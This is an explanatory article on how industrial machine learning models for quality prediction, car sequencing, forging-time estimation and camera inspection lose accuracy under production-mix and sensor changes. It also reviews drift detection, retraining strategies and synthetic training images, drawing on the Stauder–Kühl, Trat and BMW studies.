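# Robustness of industrial AI systems to changes in production mix and sensor or data conditions

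## How changes on the factory floor make a trained model wrong

Industrial AI systems are computer models that learn from a factory's past records to predict quality, monitor machines, inspect parts and plan work. Their robustness is how accurate they stay when products, machines, materials or sensors change.

A quality model uses readings such as temperatures, pressures and forces to predict a property of the finished item, often before anyone has measured it. When the prediction replaces a physical measurement, chip makers call this virtual metrology, and process plants use the term soft sensor. Monitoring models use vibration, electric current and similar signals to estimate how worn a machine or tool is. Camera inspection models sort images of parts into good and defective. Scheduling models, unlike the others, make decisions, such as which waiting job a free machine takes next. Many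 factories leave that decision to a dispatching rule, a fixed rule such as first in, first out. One trained alternative is reinforcement learning, which *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes as learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties, in a simulation or in the real world. It produces a policy, which maps the state of the factory to a decision.

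Engineers often train such a model on records from one period of production and then run it as a static model, with fixed parameters, while the factory keeps changing. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) lists many sources of change: tool wear, new product configurations, different materials, moved machines, changes in earlier process steps, recalibrated or failing sensors, faulty data transmission, the seasons, and differences between operators.

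They also measured how severe this can be, using 36 months of recordings from a test rig in San Diego where models had to identify six gases from the signals of 16 chemical sensors. They trained several common types of model on half the data from the first ten months. On the other half, the models' confidence matched their accuracy well. Over the next 26 months, every type lost a great deal of accuracy, and for most of them confidence no longer reliably indicated whether an answer was right. A gas rig is not a production line, but the task stayed the same throughout, so ageing sensors and outside influences were enough to make the models worse.

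Replacing a machine can make a trained model wrong within a day. In the robot recordings of *FactoryNet* (2026), a model trained to recognise the phase of a task on one real robot worked only weakly on another, though it carried over reasonably well to other programs on the same robot. Sometimes the physical process is the same and only the data feed differs. *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap* (2026) compared two computer-controlled machine tools and found that they logged power in different units (watts or kilowatts), as well as axis speed (millimetres per second or per minute) and spindle speed (degrees per second or revolutions per minute). A model trained on kilowatts would receive 5,000 instead of 5. Differences in how devices process images can also affect a model. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment on mobile devices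 in which differences in image compression and processing contributed to conflicting classifications for 14–17% of images.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for the inputs to a model and y for the outcome it should predict. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, that is, any change in the joint distribution p(x, y). This can be split in two ways:

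p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) measures how common each combination of inputs is, p(y|x) how likely each outcome is given those inputs, and p(y) how common each outcome is overall.

**Data drift**, also known as covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of outputs given those inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024) gives the example of temperature sensors that read slightly higher in summer than in winter, with no effect on the product. The model can still go wrong because its training data may include few examples at those temperatures.

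**Concept drift** is a change in p(y|x). *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) describes small process changes that a plant makes for efficiency, which alter how the properties of raw materials affect the finished chemical. The same readings then correspond to a product with different properties, so the relationship the model learned is out of date.

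**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. A label is the true outcome for an item, such as a measured quality value. Faulty parts are rare, so engineers may add extra ones to the training set, as Jourdan notes. Faults are then far less common in production than in the training data. Suppose a model catches 95% of faulty parts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If half the parts are faulty, 95% of its alarms are correct, but that falls to about 16% if one part in a hundred is faulty, even though the model's error rates on good and faulty parts haven't changed.

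Authors use these names loosely, and many (Jourdan among them) say "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y). They also disagree about sensors. Jourdan classes a sensor's loss of calibration as concept drift, because a given reading now corresponds to a different quality. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) treats an upstream data fault as corruption and adapting to it as a mistake, because the relation the model should learn has not changed. The better response depends largely on whether anyone will fix the sensor. Retraining on the new readings makes sense if the new calibration is permanent, but a model that has adapted to a faulty sensor will be wrong once a technician replaces the sensor.

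### When only the mix changes

The production mix is the share of a line's output that each product or variant makes up in a given period. A change in the mix can make a model much less accurate even if the products, the machines and the model stay the same.

In a hypothetical car plant, a model errs on 2% of sedans and 20% of convertibles. Its overall error rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by each type's share of production. With 90% sedans and 10% convertibles, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If summer orders shift the mix to 60% sedans and 40% convertibles, it rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%.

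| Mix (sedans/convertibles) | Errors on sedans, per 1,000 cars | Errors on convertibles, per 1,000 cars | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 18 | 20 | 3.8% |
| 60/40 | 12 | 80 | 9.2% |

The model performs exactly as well on each type as before. Somebody measured its accuracy once, on one production mix, and mistook the 3.8% for a property of the model alone.

A plant that knows the model's error for each type and next month's order book can calculate the 9.2% in advance, without any new labels. The general method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old labelled items that resemble current production. It relies on p(y|x) staying the same. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested the method on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. They scored the model by F1, a measure from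 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. When the mix of customers changed, importance weighting estimated the new score to within 0.01 on average, while assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of 0.12. When a software fault changed p(y|x) by setting half the customers' activity to zero, weighting was off by 0.16, and assuming no change was off by only 0.09.

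The forecast can fail in a factory if a variant is new or if the model does not receive the variant as an input. A new variant has no recorded error rate, so the sum is missing a term. To see the effect of a missing input, suppose a certain torque reading is equally common in both body types but precedes a defect in 1% of sedans and 10% of convertibles. A model that receives the torque but not the body type will learn a defect rate of 1.9% for that reading from a 90/10 mix. At 60/40, the correct rate is 4.6%. Relative to the model's inputs, this is concept drift, even though only the mix of orders has changed.

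### Watching the inputs and watching the errors

A plant can monitor a model's inputs or its errors, usually with a drift detector, a statistical test that raises an alarm when either has changed. Some detectors compare a recent window of data with an older one. Others, such as the Page-Hinkley test, add up small deviations and raise the alarm when the total passes a threshold. Out-of-distribution detection scores each new part by how much it differs from the training data.

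Inputs are available immediately and can be checked at no extra cost, but they cannot show whether accuracy has fallen. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* that only some shifts degrade a model, and the size of a shift does not indicate whether it will. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of data columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in updating one other column may do real harm. Input tests can also be far too sensitive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a check on supply chain models in live use, where every test for a change in the inputs was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. And if the relationship between inputs and outcomes,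 p(y|x), changes while the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, input tests cannot detect the change.

Counting errors shows directly whether the model has become less accurate, but the plant can do this only once it has the labels. In the car example, 200 labels should be enough. The model should make about 8 errors in 200 cars from the old mix and about 18 in 200 from the new one, and chance usually moves such counts by only 3 or 4. If the plant checks every car the same day, it will know by evening. If the check requires cutting a part open and the plant does this to one car in fifty, it must build 10,000 cars to get 200 labels. Warranty failures take even longer to provide labels, since a car that has not failed yet may fail next month.

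Sadeghian and colleagues describe this as two clocks, because anything based on inputs is up to date while anything based on labels lags by the label delay. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the effect of this lag in a simulation, though with mental-health data, not factory data. The share of the model's alarms that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no input monitor gave a reliable warning. When labels were instant, an alarm based on the model's errors went off soon after the decline began. When labels took a week, it went off several steps late, with each step lasting 1.7 days. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in that field, it never went off before the simulation ended.

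Factories often lack labels. When Jourdan and co-workers interviewed 15 machine learning practitioners from industry in 2022, eight brought up missing labels or maintenance records. Most of those who had experienced a failing model said they fixed it only after production had suffered, which one called a "wait and see" mode.

### What a plant can do about it

Leaving the model unchanged is reasonable when the shift is harmless, as with the warm summer readings. It also avoids the risk that a new model performs worse than the old one.

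The most common active response is retraining. A plant can retrain on a schedule, set in days or items produced, or wait for an alarm. For soft sensors, *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining daily or weekly when the process drifts slowly, and otherwise retraining once a warning measure has stayed above its threshold for several windows in a row. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict disk and job failures in data centres. They found that retraining only after an alarm used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule, provided that the detector raising the alarms was reliable.

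A model can be retrained on a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent records, or an expanding window, which keeps all records so far. In the same study, the sliding window used up to 25% less energy. Which window gives better accuracy depends on what changed. After a lasting change of supplier, old records describe a material that no longer arrives, and in an expanding window they can outnumber the new ones for months. But a sliding window of 500 cars holds only about five examples of a variant that makes up 1% of production, and none of one that the plant builds only in spring.

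Continual learning updates the existing model on new data while trying to keep what it learned before. Training on new products worsens performance on old ones because it overwrites parameters they depended on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old products into the new training data. Another is to change less of the model. In *Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Continual Learning in Visual Quality Inspection*, Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2026) froze most of an image network and trained only a small add-on as the camera inspection moved through five groups of gearbox parts. This caused clearly less forgetting than retraining the whole network when few images were stored, but with 1,000 stored images the advantage disappeared for three of the four networks they tried.

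All of these methods assume that the model should learn from the new data, but sometimes it should not. For the two machine tools with different units, multiplying by a constant was enough. Adapting is riskier when a machine is breaking down. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, studied a simulated steel rolling mill, where a detector may not distinguish a failing bearing from a switch to a new product. A model that adapts after every alarm may then learn the failing bearing as normal. They propose showing an operator how much each sensor contributes to the model's output before and after the change, and letting the operator decide whether the machine is failing. This seems sensible, but it requires an operator who knows the mill and has time to look.

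A bad update can also be undone. Sadeghian and colleagues built a system that could retrain, alert a person or return to the previous model. They expected it to do at least as well as simpler policies everywhere, but tests on 13 public or partly synthetic data streams contradicted this. When retraining cost little, policies that retrained often did better. At higher retraining costs, the system beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and doing nothing) on only four streams, and only within a limited range of costs. A plant that can retrain at very little cost may therefore do well to retrain often.

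A plant still has to make decisions while it waits for labels or repairs. For process plants, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, put the time for new samples, laboratory analysis and retraining at hours or days, during which biased estimates can affect control, alarms and scheduling. In the meantime, a scheduler can go back to a dispatching rule, and an inspection line can go back to human inspectors. The inspectors need not check every item. The car plant could send them all convertibles and keep the model for sedans, where its error rate is 2%. That would mean 100 manual inspections per 1,000 cars at the old mix and 400 at the new one.

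## Predicting which cars will fall out of order on a mixed assembly line

According to *AI for in-line vehicle sequence controlling* (Stauder and Kühl, 2021), an average car plant builds 250,000 cars a year in more than 100,000 configurations, because carmakers mostly build what customers have already ordered. Planners fix the order in which these cars will enter final assembly at least three to four days before production starts.

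Planners set the sequence partly to even out the work, since a car with many options takes longer to assemble than a plain one. According to the trade publication Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, plants aim to fill around 90% of the cycle time (the time a car spends at one station) on average. That leaves room for one car that takes longer but not for several in a row, so planners space them apart. Suppliers also receive the sequence and deliver parts such as seats in the same order, so the plant doesn't have to keep stock beside the line. If a car is missing when its turn comes, its parts arrive without it, and the line may run an empty cycle.

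### How the order comes apart

Before final assembly, a car passes through the body shop, which joins the metal sheets, and the paint shop. *Optimizing Car Resequencing on Mixed-Model Assembly Lines* (2025) explains that cars of the same colour are best painted together, because every colour change means cleaning the equipment, while final assembly needs cars with time-consuming features spread out. *ASRS sizing for recreating automotive assembly sequences* (2010) notes that repair loops and parallel stations scramble the order further.

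In the plant that Stauder and Kühl studied, bodies with rear spoilers or of rare types leave the line for manual polishing and rejoin it later. Cars for trade fairs and armoured cars get extra manual checks. Some paints need two coats, as do two-tone bodies and some convertibles. The paint shop also groups bodies into blocks of one colour, so a body in a rarely ordered colour can wait a long time for its block.

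When a paint shop groups bodies into blocks by colour, delays depend on the production mix. For example, if the shop waits until it has ten bodies for a rare colour that 1% of customers order, the first body waits while about 900 cars pass. If 3% order it, the first body waits for only about 300. This change in the mix causes concept drift, so a model that learned the old link between colour and delay will now overestimate the delay, even though it receives the colour as an input.

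A car's sequence deviation is its actual position minus its planned one, so a positive number means the car is late. If a body leaves the line and returns 500 positions later, the 500 cars behind it each move up by one. In Stauder and Kühl's data, deviations average zero but are very lopsided. The earliest car was 434 positions ahead of plan, and the latest was 5,346 behind, which is about nine days of production. *Mixed-model Sequencing with Reinsertion of Failed Vehicles* (2023) looks for sequences that avoid overloading workers even when cars drop out and return later.

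A storage buffer before final assembly can correct much of this disorder. If assembly runs 400 cars behind the paint shop, a body that comes out of paint up to 400 positions late still arrives before its turn. The plant's buffer has 653 slots, and its machinery can fetch any body at any time. Almost half the slots are reserved for restoring the order, and the rest keep assembly supplied when an earlier shop stops. (The Saarlouis plant in *Optimizing Car Resequencing on Mixed-Model Assembly Lines* has two smaller buffers, for 148 and 250 cars.) Stauder and Kühl worked with their plant's experts to set the limit of what the buffer can correct at 400 positions, about two thirds of a day's output. From here on, a delayed car is one that is more than 400 positions late.

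### The field study

Stauder and Kühl wanted to predict, before production begins, which cars would be delayed. Planners could then start those cars earlier in the sequence, so that the delay would bring them back to roughly their intended positions. Their data from a global carmaker covered 211,584 cars of 98 models, built in 2018 and 2019. Of these cars, 2.28% were delayed.

The model used only product features, such as body type, drivetrain, colour and special equipment, which the plant knows as soon as the order arrives. These features leave out machine breakdowns, missing parts and shift plans, which limits how accurate any such model can be. The data contained 356 groups of at least 50 identically configured cars, and even within a group some cars were much later than others.

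Keeping only the 21 of 198 feature families that matter to the body and paint shops improved the model's score by about 8%. Stauder and Kühl also tried adding the features of the five preceding cars, and averages over the last 100 and 600 cars to describe the recent production mix, but both additions made the score worse. The mix may still affect delays, as the colour example suggests, but the model did not learn to use it from these averages.

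The best model was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A random forest, which averages many independently built trees, did equally well statistically. In cross-validation, 50.6% of the cars that XGBoost flagged were delayed (its precision), and it flagged 44.8% of all delayed cars (its recall).

Of every 10,000 cars, about 228 are delayed. The model correctly flags 102 of these and misses 126. It also flags about 100 cars that are on time, for a total of about 226 errors. A model that never flagged any car would make 228 errors, so plain accuracy is not a useful measure here.

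Stauder and Kühl used the F2 score instead, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

In terms of counts, F2 equals 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms). A missed car therefore counts four times as much as a false alarm, which matches the plant experts' view that missing a delayed car is worse. With the numbers above, F2 is 510 / (510 + 504 + 100), or about 0.46. Flagging every car would give an F2 of 0.105.

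### Replaying two years of production

To test how the model would perform over time, Stauder and Kühl put the cars in chronological order and trained the model on the first 50,000, about a quarter of the data. They then fed it the rest as a stream. After every ten delayed cars, the system compared the model's predictions with the outcomes and could retrain it. At a delay rate of 2.28%, ten delayed cars appear in roughly 440 cars, so the system could retrain the model about every three quarters of a day.

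They compared four strategies. One was a static model that never relearns. Incremental learning adds each new batch to everything the model has learned so far. Batch retraining discards the old model and trains a new one on the latest batch alone, which contains only ten delayed cars. The fourth strategy, which they call active decision learning, retrains on the new batch alone if a drift detector raises an alarm and otherwise learns incrementally.

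The detector was the Page-Hinkley test. As *NOMAD* (2025) sets it out, the test keeps a running total of how far each value lies above the average so far:

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − δ), summed from t = 1 to T

M_T = the smallest value that m has had up to time T

alarm if m_T − M_T > λ

Here x_t is the monitored value, such as the model's error rate in batch t, and x̄_t is the average of all values up to then. The tolerance δ makes the total fall when nothing unusual happens. The threshold λ sets how much evidence is required to signal a change, so a small λ detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms.

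Suppose a model's error rate has been 4% for ten batches and then jumps to 9%, with δ at 1 percentage point and λ at 10. If the test compares each batch with a fixed 4%, every bad batch adds 9 − 4 − 1 = 4 points, and the third sets off the alarm. If only one batch were bad, the next four normal batches would cancel its 4 points. With the running average in the formula, the alarm comes one batch later, because the bad batches also raise the average they are compared with.

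Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that quality engineers have long used the same test under the name cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from a 1954 paper by Page. Engineers usually compare the data with a target or with the average from a stable period. They set δ to half the smallest shift worth catching quickly and choose λ according to how often they can tolerate a false alarm. Franck and colleagues observe that drift researchers mostly use the running average and say little about how much the process normally varies.

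That is a practical problem, because λ is in the same units as the monitored value. The scikit-multiflow documentation for *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley* gives a default λ of 50. Stauder and Kühl, who used this library for their stream, chose 5. Neither value can be interpreted without knowing the scale of the errors.

Their average F2 scores were:

| Strategy | Relearning after 10 delayed cars | After 100 | After 250 |
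|---|---|---|---|
| No relearning | 0.160 | 0.121 | 0.091 |
| Incremental learning | 0.418 | 0.382 | 0.357 |
| Batch retraining | 0.382 | 0.347 | 0.273 |
| Choice by the Page-Hinkley test | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.389 |

In the first column, the strategy with the Page-Hinkley test beat the static model by 161%, which is the study's headline result.

### How far the gain holds up

Almost all of the gain comes from relearning rather than from the drift detector. Before rounding, the Page-Hinkley strategy scored 0.4183 and plain incremental learning 0.4177. Elsewhere in the same study, the score for incremental learning is 0.4137, a discrepancy larger than the detector's advantage of 0.0006. Stauder and Kühl also tried seven values of λ from 0.05 to 10, and the scores all fell between 0.408 and 0.419, with no clear trend.

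The detector does look more useful at longer intervals, with 0.389 against 0.357 in the last column. But the figures for 100 and 250 each use the best of seven thresholds, chosen on the same stream that produced the scores. A test in a different field gave a similar result. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) replaced its own detector of changes in radio interference with a Page-Hinkley test, and the results were statistically indistinguishable. Performance depended on how the system adapted after it detected a change.

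The size of the gain is also uncertain because Stauder and Kühl's tables are inconsistent. The static model scores 0.160 in two tables and 0.062 in a third, and batch retraining scores either 0.382 or 0.265. Using the lower static score would raise the improvement from 161% to nearly 580%. Relearning clearly helped, but neither percentage deserves much weight.

The first row of the table is also odd. A model that never relearns should make the same predictions whatever the relearning interval, yet its score falls from 0.160 to 0.091. This is probably because the study averages F2 over batches, and the interval determines which cars share a batch. Stauder and Kühl recommend short intervals because the scores are higher there, but some of the difference may come from the averaging.

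Cross-validation gave an F2 of 0.458, compared with 0.160 for the static model in the stream. This method splits the data into parts, here twelve, and tests the model on each part after training it on all the others. In nearly every round, the model had therefore trained on cars built after the ones it was tested on, which is impossible in a working plant. Drift does not explain the whole gap, because the cross-validated model trained on about 180,000 cars and the static model on only 50,000. Still, a plant that relied on the cross-validation score would have expected an F2 almost three times as high as the static model achieved.

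Even with relearning, performance was erratic. The F2 score averaged 0.418 but ranged from 0 to 1 across single batches, with a standard deviation of 0.39. With only ten delayed cars in a batch, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15 if all delayed cars were equally hard to catch. So the model must have caught nearly all the delayed cars in some batches and almost none in others. Stauder and Kühl attribute this to local patterns that their system could not capture. One plausible explanation is that similar cars run late together, for example when a rare colour is waiting for its block. A model that has just seen such a group would do well on the next few cars, then fail when a different kind of car starts running late. Planners can't rely on the average score, because the model may miss every delayed car in the next batch.

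The whole deployment was simulated, and the simulation was easier than real use in at least one respect. Planners need the forecast when they fix the sequence, three to four days or more before production. At that point, the plant would not yet know the outcomes for at least the last four relearning cycles, since each lasts less than a day. Stauder and Kühl describe no such delay in their simulation. If local patterns change within days, relearning would help less in practice than it did in the simulation.

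Nobody acted on the predictions either. Stauder and Kühl write that managers could cut the number of cars missing from the assembly sequence by almost half, but this assumes that planners can prevent the delay of every car the model correctly flags. Planners would also have to move the about 100 cars per 10,000 that the model flags wrongly, and these might then arrive too early and push others back. Once planners start moving cars, a flagged car that arrives on time because someone moved it will look like a false alarm, and a model that relearns from this data will learn not to flag such cars. Stauder and Kühl acknowledge that the system is valid only as long as nobody acts on it, and that relearning would have to take such interventions into account.

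The carmaker benefited from the project without moving any cars. The model drew attention to one type of car that regularly needed rework in the body shop because of inadequate tooling, a problem the plant can fix directly.

### Estimating how long each step takes

Every car on an assembly line gets the same cycle time, so planners worry mainly about the sequence. In a workshop that makes parts to order, they also need to know how long each step will take. They add up the expected durations to promise a delivery date and reserve machines. If forging takes two hours longer than planned, the next machine, a lathe, either stands idle or starts another job, and every later step shifts. Dispatching rules such as shortest job first need the same estimates, as do many learned scheduling policies.

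For the doctoral thesis *Robust Concept Drift Handling for Industrial Applications* at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Trat (2026) worked with a German forging company of more than 200 employees. Experienced staff there used to estimate the durations of production steps once, without updating them, and the estimates were imprecise. Trat used about 100,000 records from January 2019 to February 2021, covering 22 types of step, including forging, sawing, milling and packaging. The inputs were 21 features describing the material, staff attendance and planning. Trat suspects that material shortages, absences during the pandemic, seasonal effects and new machines all changed how long steps took.

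Trat's method keeps several models at once instead of choosing between keeping and discarding an old one. One stable model starts out trained on historical data. When a drift detector raises an alarm, the system adds a new model that learns only from data after that point, up to three. The final estimate is a weighted average in which the newer models gradually gain weight. If another alarm comes when all three places are taken, the system compares the stable model with any newer model that has processed at least 1,000 records. The model with the lowest average error over its lifetime becomes the stable one. If the stable model stays the same, the system drops the oldest of the newer models it compared to make room.

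The detector is also made up of several detectors. In the forging case, four detectors each monitored a different measure of the model's error, and the system reacted only if three of them raised an alarm within 100 batches. One was a Page-Hinkley test with a λ of 19,888. In a second case, on furniture deliveries, the best λ was about 1.48 million because the errors were much larger.

Trat trained each model on the oldest 10,000 records. Each model then went through the rest in batches of 25, predicting each batch before learning from it. The table shows how far off, on average, the estimates for a single step were.

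| Method | Mean absolute error | In hours and minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Static random forest | 7,510 s | 2 h 5 min |
| Random forest retrained on all data after every batch | 5,300 s | 1 h 28 min |
| Best existing adaptive method | 4,800 s | 1 h 20 min |
| Trat's models with one detector | 4,248 s | 1 h 11 min |
| Trat's models with four detectors | 4,214 s | 1 h 10 min |

The full method's error was 44% lower than the static model's. Retraining an ordinary random forest on all the data achieved two thirds of that reduction. The full method's error was still about 20% lower than the retrained forest's, which is worth having if a late job holds up other machines.

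It is doubtful that drift detection explains much of this remaining advantage. The full method raised only one alarm in two years of forging data, and using four detectors instead of one saved 34 seconds per step. Even after an alarm, the new model gains influence slowly. With the best settings, its weight starts at 1% and grows by 1% of its current value with each batch, so it takes about 370 batches, or five to ten weeks at this company, to reach its maximum of 40%. Trat also tested a version made of ordinary random forests, which never detected any drift. It therefore remained a single forest that kept retraining on up to 100,000 records, practically the whole dataset. Its error was 4,376 seconds, far below the 5,300 of the forest retrained on all data. Reacting to drift cannot explain that difference, so something else in the training set-up presumably does.

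The system was also used to predict the time from order to delivery for furniture, using about 1.5 million records from January 2022 to June 2023. The detectors raised more alarms here, 67 in all. Several came during peak phases of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which Trat links to timber shortages. The system's average error was 4.5 days, compared with 11.6 for the static model and 5.8 for retraining on all the data. Again, combining four error-based detectors with a fifth detector did only about 1% better than using a single one.

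Trat selected the best settings on the same data that produced these scores, which usually makes a method look better than it is. This matters less in the forging case, because with a single detector every setting Trat tried beat all the existing methods. The more serious limitation is that the tests assumed the true duration was known immediately. A forging company needs the estimate when it plans the order, but it learns the true duration only when the step ends, which may be much later. In a student project that Trat set up, delayed labels considerably raised the error for furniture deliveries, though the error stayed well below the static model's.

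## Camera inspection at BMW when a car variant is new

Relearning helped to predict late cars and forging times because the plants kept producing new outcomes to learn from, but a car variant that has just reached the line has produced none. Camera inspection models in vehicle assembly mostly check that a part is present and is the right one for that car, and they learn from labelled photographs. A rare variant may supply only a handful of these in months. Photographs of defects are scarcer still, and making defects to photograph is expensive. Huber, Knoll and Guthe (2025) point out in *Fully-Synthetic Training for Visual Quality Inspection in Automotive Production* that changes to the production system can also degrade an existing inspection model, and the plant then has to collect photographs and retrain it again.

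BMW has used learned camera checks in series production since 2018. *Fast, efficient, reliable*, a BMW press release by Hemmerle, describes how employees photograph a part from several angles and mark possible deviations. A server then trains a network on about 100 images, sometimes overnight. At the Dingolfing plant, one such check compares the model badge on each finished car with the order. Hemmerle says these checks are 100% reliable after a test run and perhaps some adjustments, largely regardless of lighting and exact camera position, but gives no test results. A later study by Huber of BMW and colleagues there and at the University of Bayreuth gives reason to doubt that such models handle change so well.

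### Rendering the missing photographs

Huber and colleagues trained inspection models without any photographs of the parts to be inspected. A carmaker has three-dimensional design data for its parts, so it can render images of a variant or a defect that the line has hardly ever produced. The rendering software has the position of every screw, so it can also label the images automatically. However, the distribution shift between rendered and real images, called the domain gap, can make a model fail on the real ones.

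They produced the images as follows:

1. They load the design data into NVIDIA Omniverse, a 3D rendering program. The virtual car has to be at the same stage of assembly as the real one in front of the camera.
2. They put a virtual camera roughly where the real one stands, and behind the scene a cube that carries a photograph of the real background.
3. For every image, a script gives each component a random material from a collection of 115, so a screw can end up with a surface that no real screw has.
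4. The script lights the scene with one of 16 panoramic recordings of indoor light, turns the panorama, and changes the colour and strength of the light. It also moves and tilts the camera a little, while keeping the part in view.
5. Finally, it adds random noise to the pixels to imitate a camera sensor.

Producing an image takes about two seconds, so a set of 10,000 takes less than six hours. Training took about four more hours on two graphics cards. Once somebody has set up the scene, a plant could therefore have a model for a new variant within a day.

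### Why unrealistic images can work better than realistic ones

Tobin and co-workers introduced this method, called domain randomization, in 2017. According to *CNN-Based Camera Pose Estimation and Localisation of Scan Images* (2025), they randomised the size, shape, position and colour of objects in crude renderings, and a robot arm trained on these images learned to pick objects in a real, cluttered room.

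To see why this can work, think of an image as the product of two things:

image = g(s, n)

Here s is what the model should recognise, such as the shape and position of a screw, and n is everything else, such as materials, light and camera angle. Realistic rendering tries to reproduce the n of the factory. If the rendered plastic is slightly too glossy, it is too glossy in every training image, and the model may learn to rely on the gloss. Domain randomization instead varies n so widely that the real factory's conditions should fall within the range.

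The wide range also removes shortcuts. If every screw in the training images is bright steel on dark plastic, a model can find screws by brightness alone, without learning their shape. Randomizing the materials makes brightness unreliable and leaves shape as a reliable clue. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) gives the same reason for using random backgrounds, which push a model to ignore the background and attend to parts, hands and tools.

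Nobody checks the method's random images against the real factory. Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026) note in *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* that many of the images may therefore be irrelevant to the task, and that they may not cover the conditions that matter.

### Three inspections on the line

Huber and colleagues tried the method on three inspections. The first checks for two screws, one above and one below the door lock. The second checks for a plastic cover under the door handle, which is harder to see because it is partly hidden, badly lit and made of the same material as its surroundings. The third distinguishes 12 type labels on the rear of the car, some of which differ by a single letter, such as xDrive20d and xDrive20i.

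For each inspection, they trained two common detection networks, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, once on real photographs and once on 10,000 rendered images. They set aside a fifth of the rendered images for validation. All the networks were already pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, so "fully synthetic" here means trained without photographs of these inspections. Every test used real photographs.

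| Inspection | Real training photographs | Test photographs | YOLOv8 accuracy, real / synthetic training | Faster R-CNN accuracy, real / synthetic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock screws | 360 good, 40 defective | 460 good, 40 defective | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Door opener cover | 360 good, 40 defective | 80 good, 20 defective | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Type labels | 1,800 (150 per label) | 180 (15 per label) | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.98 |

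These differences are small. For the screws, a difference of 0.01 is five photographs out of 500. The clearest gain was on the type labels, where YOLOv8's recall rose from 0.91 with real photographs to 0.99 with synthetic images. The safer conclusion is that synthetic images did no worse than real ones on these tasks, rather than that they did better.

The tests also contain few defects. A model that catches all 40 missing screws could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%, the upper 95% confidence bound. For 20 missing covers, the bound is about 14%. A plant that wants to know whether its model fails to detect one missing screw in a hundred needs far more test photographs.

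None of the three inspections involved a variant that was new to the plant. But the model trained on rendered images had no photographs of the 12 labels in its training data, so in that respect all of them were new to it. The comparison model was trained on 150 photographs of each label. If a plant builds 1,000 cars a day and only one car in 1,000 carries a particular label, collecting 150 photographs of that label would take 150 production days.

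### The test on 300 deliberately varied photographs

Nearly every score on the production photographs was close to 1, so Huber and colleagues could not tell which choices in the rendering mattered. They took 300 new photographs of the door lock by hand, away from the line. They changed the camera angle, background and lighting, removed part of the door's interior, and partly covered the door with other objects. They then tested YOLOv8 after training it on real photographs and on three kinds of rendered image, averaging four training runs for each.

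| Training images | Accuracy on production photographs | Accuracy on the varied photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs from the line | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Rendered, random complex materials | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Rendered, as realistic as possible | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Rendered, random plain colours | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The model trained on real photographs lost half its accuracy on the varied photographs. Its production score of 0.99 was high because the training and test photographs came from the same line, with similar cameras, lighting and surroundings. That score is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy if none of this changes, but it is little help in predicting what happens when a technician moves the camera. The first two models were one point apart on production photographs and 24 points apart on the varied ones, a gap nobody could have predicted from the production scores.

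The realistic renderings were also computer-generated, yet they did worse than the real photographs on both tests, so having more images does not by itself explain the advantage of rendering. Their poor results may partly reflect how hard realism is to achieve. Huber and colleagues note that modelling light and surfaces accurately can take more effort than photographing real cars. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the level of realism a factory team can achieve than against realism in general.

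Variety alone does not explain the result either, since random plain colours did badly on the production line. Huber and colleagues suggest that complex materials add much more variance, but this does not explain why the model trained on plain colours did better on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. They also did not test the obvious alternative of photographing real doors under many lights and from many angles. A plant that already has plenty of cars of a given variant might gain much of the same robustness this way.

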